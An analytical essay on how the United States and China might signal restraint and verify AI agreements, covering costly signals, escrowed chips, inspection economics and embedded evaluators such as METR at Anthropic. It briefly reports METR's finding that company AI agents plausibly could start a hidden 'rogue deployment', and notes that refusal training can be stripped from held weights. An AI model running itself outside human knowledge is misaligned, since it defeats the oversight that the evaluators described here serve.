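| Mechanism | The rival attacks early | The leader tramples | The leader holds back | What the leader does if the rival waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | −4 | −2 | 0 | Holds back |
| Sunk costs | −16 | −2 | −12 | Tramples |
| Installment costs | −4 | −2 | −12 | Tramples |
| Reducible costs | −16 | −2 | 0 | Holds back |

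Sunk and installment costs of any size give the leader no reason not to trample, because it bears them either way. They also can't reveal its motives. An exploiter would gain 10 by trampling and save 4 by avoiding war, so only a cost above 14 would put it off. A security seeker would save only the 4, so a much smaller cost would already deter it. In Kydd's model, an early sacrifice can separate the two types because it hurts an exploiter more, but here it hurts both equally and the exploiter has more to gain.

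Tying hands and reducible costs can reveal motives only in an odd case, where the exploiter fears losing its lead so much that it would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused, and the cost is at least V_D + c, or 14 here. The exploiter would then refuse to send the signal, and the rival would know it was facing an exploiter.

### Why the hardest case may not be the real one

The penalty has to be larger than the prize, which may grow. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift* problem. A sum that would ruin a country today might be trivial once AI had made it several times richer, and other countries could do little to punish a state that dominated them.

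They also describe a *type shift* problem, in which a well-meaning government gives way to an aggressive one, or becomes aggressive as its power grows. By their calculation, the rival should still attack if it puts the chance of such a change above c divided by V_B, or 20 percent in the example. This assumes that a newly aggressive leader would exploit the rival, which is right if the signal only showed what the old leaders wanted. If the penalty would generally deter exploiters, a change of leader matters only if the new one values domination more than avoiding the penalty.

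The rival's uncertainty makes reassurance easier. Suppose it sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, the same chance that the United States would then get it first, and the same chance that the United States would then use it to trample others. The combined danger is 12.5 percent, low enough in this example that the rival would wait even without a signal. Patell and Guest think real governments are more likely to be in this position than to be certain of the worst. A measure that lowered the perceived danger by a few percentage points could therefore prevent a war, even if it was far too weak to deter a determined exploiter.

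Some Americans would see such restraint as an undue concession. Patell and Guest answer that it is meant to protect the United States from a war, and that Washington sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than victory. They admit that a rival might use the same methods to extract less reasonable promises.

### Measures that Washington could take now

No single measure available today would be enough, in their view, but several together might be. Diplomacy is mostly cheap talk, but regular meetings let officials renew their assurances as governments change and find out whether the other side believes them.

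The United States could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into *model specifications*, the documents that set out how a developer wants its model to behave. The rule would be some evidence of American intentions even if engineers could get round it, and a public procedure for changing it would make it easier to see if the United States changed its mind. But developers still can't make models follow such documents reliably, and chips that could enforce limits on a model's abilities may take several years to develop.

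Other measures concern the people and institutions that would decide whether to use the advantage. Washington could appoint officials with a record of restraint. It could also tell Congress more about its most secret weapons programmes, though this might alarm a rival by suggesting that new AI weapons were on the way.

Congress could demand a say before any *first strike*, an attack meant to prevent the victim from hitting back. The law would need to cover attacks by AI systems, which might involve no soldiers and end within hours. A 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Covert action would need separate rules, because a president can sometimes delay telling most of the members of Congress who oversee it. These changes would help Beijing mainly by adding delay and publicity, since Congress is not obviously friendlier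 to China than the president is.

### Deposits, locks and automatic penalties

The stronger measures would depend on technology or political will that doesn't yet exist. The most interesting is *escrow*, in which the United States deposits something valuable with a third party and gets it back only if it keeps its word. The deposit is a reducible cost, meaning one that the United States can recover by cooperating. It is hard to decide when to return it, because a patient deceiver could cooperate until it got the deposit back and then attack.

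Patell and Guest suggest chips as the deposit. The United States would keep a large number of them in a country it did not control and go on using them remotely. It would never need them back, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. To save the chips, the United States would have to strike the host and the rival at the same moment. The deposit might still be too small, because a country with powerful AI might soon have plenty of other chips. Patell and Guest also mention historical treasures as an alternative, because AI would not make those more plentiful.

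*Active shields* are weapons that physically cannot start a war. A weapon that fires only after an enemy attack would have to detect the attack, and both sides would have reasons to fool it. A missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace would be simpler to build, because it would only need to detect its own location. But the rival would also want proof that the United States had no large arsenal of weapons without this safeguard.

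*Automatic degradation* would punish a first strike by damaging the attacker's own assets, for example by cutting power to its military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar rule, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to stop them. A false alarm that cut power to data centres could be disastrous, and a rival might try to cause one.

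Patell and Guest also consider a *foreclosure guarantee*, which would make trampling impossible instead of expensive. The United States might build AI that lacked the abilities needed for trampling or always refused to use them. But AI that was good at ordinary science could still invent a weapon, and AI that refused to help might build a successor that would help. Forcing each generation to pass the refusal on to the next would reduce people's ability to correct a system that had gone wrong.

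They conclude that the United States would find it very difficult to reassure a rival that was sure of the worst, and might need technical breakthroughs to do it. They are more hopeful about reassuring a rival that is unsure.

### What a deceiver would lose

Most offers between AI rivals involve much less than this, so the loss needed to deter a deceiver is also smaller. The table applies the four mechanisms to offers that a government or company could make.

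| Offer | Mechanism | What a deceiver would lose | What a deceiver would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving chips idle | Installment costs | Computing time, for as long as it keeps up the pretence | Credit for restraint, at little cost if it has other chips |
| Placing chips in a third country | Reducible costs | The chips, once it breaks its word | Use of them until then |
| A public pledge with a penalty | Tying hands | The penalty, if anyone can collect it | Time |
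| A domestic law | Tying hands | Freedom to act quickly and in secret | Credit for restraint, especially if the law exempts secret programmes |
| Paying for joint research | Sunk and installment costs | Some money | Knowledge and contacts |
| Admitting foreign observers | Installment costs | Secrecy at the sites they visit | Credibility, if the real work is elsewhere |
| Publishing its best model | Sunk costs | Its lead, if it has one | Users and influence, if it is behind |

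**Idle chips** are expensive. A $10 billion cluster that stays useful for four years loses more than $200 million of its value each month it sits unused. That is a lot for a company, but not for a government that expects to dominate the world. Leaving chips idle would also be a stronger signal from China, which is short of compute, than from the United States. But a rival has to know why the chips are idle. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong were not evidence of Chinese restraint, because Beijing had held them back for other reasons.

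**Chips in a third country** are probably the best of these candidates, because a deceiver who cheated would lose them and could not get them back by waiting. But their owner could still train models on them, so the arrangement would not slow anyone down. It would therefore suit a promise about how a country uses AI better than a promise to stop building it.

A pledge is only as credible as the penalty for breaking it. A company can sign a contract that makes it pay if it resumes a training run early, and a court can enforce that contract. No court could easily collect from Washington or Beijing, so a government would have to deposit the money beforehand. Governments may be unwilling to do this, since they tend to avoid tying their hands, as Reiter (2025) argues in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*.

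**A domestic law** is harder to abandon than a speech, particularly in a country with independent courts. China's courts answer to the Communist Party, so a Chinese law would bind China's leaders less. *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, published in September 2026, shows that a state which commits itself beforehand to a rule for sending signals, through a law or an automated system, can use signals that require much less sacrifice. The paper deals with threats, but a similar rule might reassure a rival. A law could require American officials to notify Beijing whenever an American company began a training run above a certain size. Sending a notice takes little effort, but if Beijing believed that officials obeyed the law, the absence of a notice would suggest that no such run had begun.

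A deceiver could easily fund joint research, so it matters whether a joint institution is a commitment or a costly signal, a distinction Martin (2010) draws in *International Institutions*. A government that wanted only to look cooperative would pay its share of a joint safety institute, but it would be much less willing to let the institute control something the government needed, such as a large computing cluster.

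**Foreign observers** can expose a deceiver if they choose where and when to go (see the section on inspection). If the host chooses, a deceiver can show them a clean site.

Publishing a model means most when the developer is in the lead, but withholding one can also be a sacrifice. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic announced it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at hacking. Anthropic instead gave selected technology companies access so that they could improve their defences first. It gave up sales, at least for a time, which might reassure people who feared that criminals would use the model. It would do little to reassure an official in Beijing, who would see an American company keeping a powerful hacking tool and choosing who could use it, as a company that wanted American dominance might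 also do.

### What makes AI harder

**Software is easy to copy and hide.** Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". They still urge the United States to take safety steps alone and with others, partly because China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence. Patell and Guest explain that a signal about a model works only if the rival believes that the model it knows about is harmless and that no other powerful model exists. Even the known model could change after a demonstration, because anyone who holds its weights can cheaply remove the training that makes it refuse requests.

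**A company's promise does not bind its government.** If Anthropic left its largest cluster idle, the Pentagon could still buy what it wanted from a competitor. Yet rivals may see a company's abilities as the state's own. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who saw AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as evidence of American state power. An American company may therefore add to Beijing's fears without being able to relieve them. A government would have to join the promise, and CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* recommends combining public and private messages and actions for a similar reason.

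A lead can grow within months, so a signal that becomes convincing through years of repetition, as Gorbachev's did, may come too late. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can each race or slow down and would both lose everything in a disaster. A disaster becomes more likely as the leading model gets further ahead of safety work. The firms slow down out of self-interest if the danger is great enough, but race if it is small.

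In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can hide its newest abilities for a fixed time before deploying them. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes a slowdown harder to sustain. Disclosing internal models early would therefore be a useful signal, because a sincere firm would give up some commercial secrecy, while a deceiver would lose the hidden lead that made cheating worthwhile.

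**Officials may contradict the signal in public.** Suppose a concession has raised a government's trust from 0.3 to 0.63, just above the 0.625 it needed in the earlier worked example. An official on the other side then says on television that the concession is meant to keep the rival dependent, much as Lutnick did over the H20. If such a remark is twice as likely to come from an exploitative country as from a sincere one, trust falls to 0.46, and the government should refuse.

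## Can inspection take the place of trust?

An official's careless remark can undo a concession because the concession only changed what the other government believed. A government that could look inside its rival's data centres would have to take less on trust. This is the hope behind *verification*, or checking that the other side keeps an agreement. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes tools that would let both countries slow down "without having to naively trust one another". But inspectors usually learn more than they need to check an agreement, and Moscow refused both the Baruch Plan and Open Skies, which also offered inspection.

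### Why an honest country might refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for arms races, is incomplete, because a country can show that it isn't cheating by letting the other side inspect it. If inspectors would notice any violation at once, it would not matter whether the country was a security seeker or an exploiter. Countries seldom agree to such inspections because an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles may also see how to attack it.

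In one model, a state can arm in secret, and its rival can reward it for holding back or respond with war or an arms build-up of its own. For a deal to hold, inspections must catch cheating often enough to deter it, but they must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. A deal with inspectors is possible only if some level of openness meets both conditions.

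Suppose a country gains 3 by cheating undetected and loses 2 if inspectors catch it. If they catch it with probability q, its expected gain from cheating is 3(1 − q) − 2q, which is zero when q is 0.6. Inspectors must therefore catch cheating at least 60 percent of the time to deter it. If the host can safely admit inspectors who catch it 75 percent of the time, the two sides can settle on any detection rate between 60 and 75 percent. If admitting inspectors becomes dangerous once they can catch cheating 40 percent of the time, no scheme will work, even if neither country means to cheat.

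A country can sometimes check that a rival is keeping an agreement without entering its territory. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships and relied on spies and newspapers to check compliance, since a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide. Limits on aircraft or armies would have needed inspectors, and the powers reached no such agreement. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few weapons it had, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". It also feared that France would then stop believing British promises to defend it.

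Better inspection methods can also make a deal possible. Early in the INF Treaty talks, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. The two sides later agreed to a narrower scheme. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the banned SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25 and differed only in its warheads. The Americans devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was banned, without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

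Iraq shows how badly a refusal of inspection can be misread. It had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The places they most wanted to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security. Washington was trying to have him overthrown at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. But he had good reason to fear spying whether or not he had weapons, so his obstruction was poor evidence that he did.

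### What inspectors would see in AI

Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict between openness and security to be worst when the forbidden activity resembles ordinary civilian work, or when it takes place near other secrets. AI meets the first condition, since a data centre that trains a forbidden model looks much like one that serves customers. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that governments don't want to limit valuable civilian uses of a technology in order to control its military ones. The second condition varies by site, because an intelligence agency's data centre may hold almost nothing but state secrets and a company's commercial one may hold few.

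| What inspectors check | What they could establish | What else they might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | How much compute a country has declared, and how much is missing | Targets for a missile or cyberattack |
| Data centres | Whether a site has the equipment its owner declared | The site's security arrangements and weak points |
| Training runs | Whether a developer stayed within a limit | Its data and methods, which a rival could copy |
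| Finished models | Whether a model has a forbidden ability | How to attack the model, or how to get more out of it |

Chips are the easiest of these to count. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that every chip inspectors account for leaves fewer for a secret programme. If a country has a million advanced chips and inspectors know what 950,000 of them are doing, it can hide at most 50,000, plus any it has smuggled in or made in secret. But an army that depends on its chips won't want a rival to know where they all are. Harack and colleagues suggest putting such chips in sealed containers with monitoring equipment, so that the owner could move them to undisclosed places while inspectors still knew what the chips were doing.

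Inspection is harder when sites may be undeclared, because a country can hardly prove that it has no hidden laboratory. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) claims that outsiders could detect a secret site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip, but it bases this on a single earlier analysis and concedes that nobody has established how small a site would have to be to escape notice. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could hide data centers on the seabed and whether heat, sound or images would reveal them. Nobody is sure whether anyone could build an underwater site large enough to train a frontier model.

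*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection visits to declared sites as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. An inspector who counts the chips during a visit doesn't know what they will run afterwards. The most thorough level of audit, meant to detect a host that is actively deceiving its inspectors, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Nuclear inspection offers some guidance, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the methods of the UN's nuclear agency one by one. But nuclear inspectors measure physical things against agreed standards, and no comparable measurement shows that a model is harmless.

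### Proving compliance without giving up secrets

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal scheme would show each country that the other was following the rules while keeping both countries' most important secrets safe. In a report from the same group, Harack and colleagues propose a way to get close to this for computing in data centres. It relies on a *cryptographic commitment*, a short string of characters calculated from a file. The string doesn't reveal the file's contents, but anyone who later receives the file can confirm that the string came from it.

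A country would first produce such strings for the code, data and models that its data centres used, and give the strings to its rival. Later it would bring the files themselves to a neutral data centre that the two countries had built and guarded together. The computers there would check the files against the strings, test them and report only whether the country had kept the rules. The rival could keep its tests secret too, so the country could not prepare for them.

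The strings are useful only if they cover everything the data centre did. Some leading AI chips already have a feature called *confidential computing*, which lets two parties run a calculation on private data and see only the result. Harack and colleagues think it could provide trustworthy strings. The alternative is to put recording devices in the network equipment between the chips. These could be simple, and the two countries could make them together in older factories or test each other's, perhaps within months. Adding a new monitoring feature to the AI chips would take several years and probably require help from Nvidia and Huawei. Even then, nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a government could not rule out a hidden function.

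Some researchers conclude that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing in 2025 but might be able to after a few years of serious work. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can train a large model across many small sites. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons. Verification helps little with sales of chips and transfers of knowledge, because the sender still has to accept the risk that the receiver will misuse them. Better inspection would therefore help more with an agreement to slow AI development than with sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200.

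Their estimate depends on governments paying for the work and agreeing on who hosts the neutral data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty objections may stop a scheme before technical limits do. It does not explain how Washington and Beijing would check each other's enforcement.

### Why a pause gets harder to check

A scheme that works on the first day of an agreement may not work two years later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that both pause work on stronger models, one of them six months behind the other. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, with the latter accounting for 81 percent of its progress at the start. The follower has less to pick up as it gets closer, so it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped.

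Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and compute doubles every six months. The gap between their models stays the same, but a follower that started cheating later would have more compute to cheat with. After a year of compliance, the follower could reach the leader's frozen level in 8.6 months, and after two years, in 5.7 months.

Gan gives each government a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. A government that cheats gets 3.2 if the other finds out too late, but 1.0 if the other finds out in time and restarts its programme. If inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability p, cheating is worth 3.2(1 − p) + 1.0p. That equals 2.5 when p is about 0.32, so inspection has to succeed only about one time in three to remove the gain from cheating. But as the follower's catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same chance, and faster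 inspection costs more.

| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Slowest average time to a finding that still deters | Value of the pause after paying for inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 months | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so after 18.9 months both governments would rather race than pay for enough inspection. Halving the cost of inspection raises this limit to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out a pause. If a government needs two months to restart its programme after a finding, the limit falls to 10.9 months. If both countries also commit to equal safety research and inspectors can confirm it, the pause is worth more and could last 25.5 months.

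Rivals with similar compute have less time. A follower still six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. A pause between them could not begin at the standard cost, but it could at half that cost. American chip controls may therefore make a pause easier to verify while making China less willing to join one.

Gan's payoffs and inspection cost are illustrative, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the dates. The model's assumptions also favour inspection in some ways. They count only the resources inspection uses and, as Gan notes, leave out the damage from exposed secrets, which Coe and Vaynman emphasise. A one-in-three chance of detection is enough to deter a calculating rival, but a rival that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Keeping that figure below 10 percent would take about six times as much inspection at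 the start, at a cost of 5.2 against a gain of 1.5. Leaders who think losing the race would be permanent would probably ask for about that much assurance.

Catching cheating also achieves nothing if the side that catches it won't respond. Gan tests the much higher risks of catastrophe in the scenario behind the model, where a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. With those risks, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart, so the follower could cheat without fear. Safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, so the threat to restart becomes believable after about six months, but by month 10.4 inspection has become too expensive.

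The follower's catch-up time shrinks only because compute keeps growing. A pause that also froze the number of chips would prevent that, but inspectors would then have to watch chip factories, and both countries would give up computing power that their customers want.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's slowdown plan depends on embedded evaluators, a form of inspection that has already begun. In September 2026 he called them "the key step for *verifiability*" of any promise to slow down, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught problems like the Hugging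 Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, says it has taken steps toward becoming an embedded evaluator.

Between February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, examine their most capable internal models (METR, *Frontier Risk Report*, 2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

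Anthropic went further in October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. It was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, using company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove sensitive details (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

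METR published its first findings from this deeper access on 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The public version of Anthropic's report had said that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The difference between the two versions is small, but only someone with the private one could have pointed it out.

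Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to withhold information that could "accelerate other AI developers". This is the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe, and the two organisations handled it sensibly. The evaluators saw the removed evidence and gave the public their judgement, and they could say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether their conclusions depended on what was missing.

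That works only for readers who trust METR. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026), SE Gyges wrote that METR had too few staff and close social ties to the industry, and that Anthropic could take away any power METR had over it. METR itself had disclosed that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some AI company staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

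A Chinese official would have further objections. METR is American, and Anthropic chose it and can ask it to leave. METR examines safety, but Beijing would mainly want to know whether American laboratories had slowed down. Chinese developers are presumably among those the cuts should not help. Even an honest report on Anthropic would not cover its competitors or the Pentagon.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading companies signed in September 2026, extends outside checking to more firms. According to Anthropic, a signatory, the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Unless someone sets common standards first, some auditors may start work without knowing what to measure against. The accord is voluntary, and the companies hire the auditors. It may reassure Americans, but it gives Beijing no right to inspect anything or to choose the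 inspectors.

A foreign government would probably want its own experts inside the company, or people from a third country whom both sides had chosen. Anthropic won't sell its services to companies under Chinese control, so it is unlikely to give Chinese inspectors the access its employees have. Coe and Vaynman say that a third party can in principle avoid the conflict between openness and security, if both sides believe that it will report violations and that the rival's spies won't get into it. Iraq had reason to doubt that spies would be kept out.

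### Monitoring through chips

Governments may find it easier to let in inspection equipment than inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reviews ways to check where exported chips are and who uses them. In one, an auditor on a video call directs someone with a camera through a data centre to find the restricted chips. These methods detect violations but don't prevent them. The paper suggests that governments could try them out on exports and later use them to check compliance with international AI agreements.

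The technical case for this is good, but after the dispute over backdoors in the H20, Beijing would probably distrust methods first used to enforce American controls. These methods would let Washington see what happens in Chinese data centres without letting Beijing see into American ones. A scheme that put the same equipment in both countries' data centres would be easier to accept, but no such equipment is in use, and the chips already installed in both countries would need it too.

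### The trust that remains

Inspection can lower the amount of trust a government needs. In the earlier worked example, accepting an offer was worth 3 if the rival was sincere, and a government that stood to lose 50 to an exploiter needed trust of 0.94 to accept. Suppose inspectors catch cheating in time nine times out of ten, and that catching it in time cuts the loss to 1. The average loss to an exploiter falls to 5.9 and the trust needed to 0.66. If inspectors succeeded 99 times out of 100, the government would need trust of 0.33, so one that began with 0.3 should still narrowly refuse.

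Inspection can therefore take the place of trust on matters inspectors can observe, such as how many chips a declared site holds or whether a training run exceeded a limit. Inspectors cannot tell what a government will do when the agreement ends. A patient exploiter would keep every rule of a five-year agreement while its stock of chips grew, then resume training the day after the agreement ended. Until then, its inspection reports would look the same as a security seeker's. Negotiators can limit this danger by capping chips as well as training, or by lifting the limits on both countries gradually.

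Inspection also reveals nothing about work it doesn't cover. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how governments might verify compliance with limits on research itself, which would matter if researchers found better methods using little compute. A pause on training doesn't stop the use of existing models, so a country could comply fully and still use them to break into its rival's networks.

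Governments sometimes agree to arms control before they trust each other. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political change inside a rival, such as a new leader, can lead states that had expected deception to take a calculated risk and sign agreements with intensive inspection. The equipment and procedures for inspection would have to be ready before such a moment. Harack and colleagues recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, which either government could start doing alone. Inspectors could then visit without seeing much else, and a government would have one fewer excuse for refusing them.
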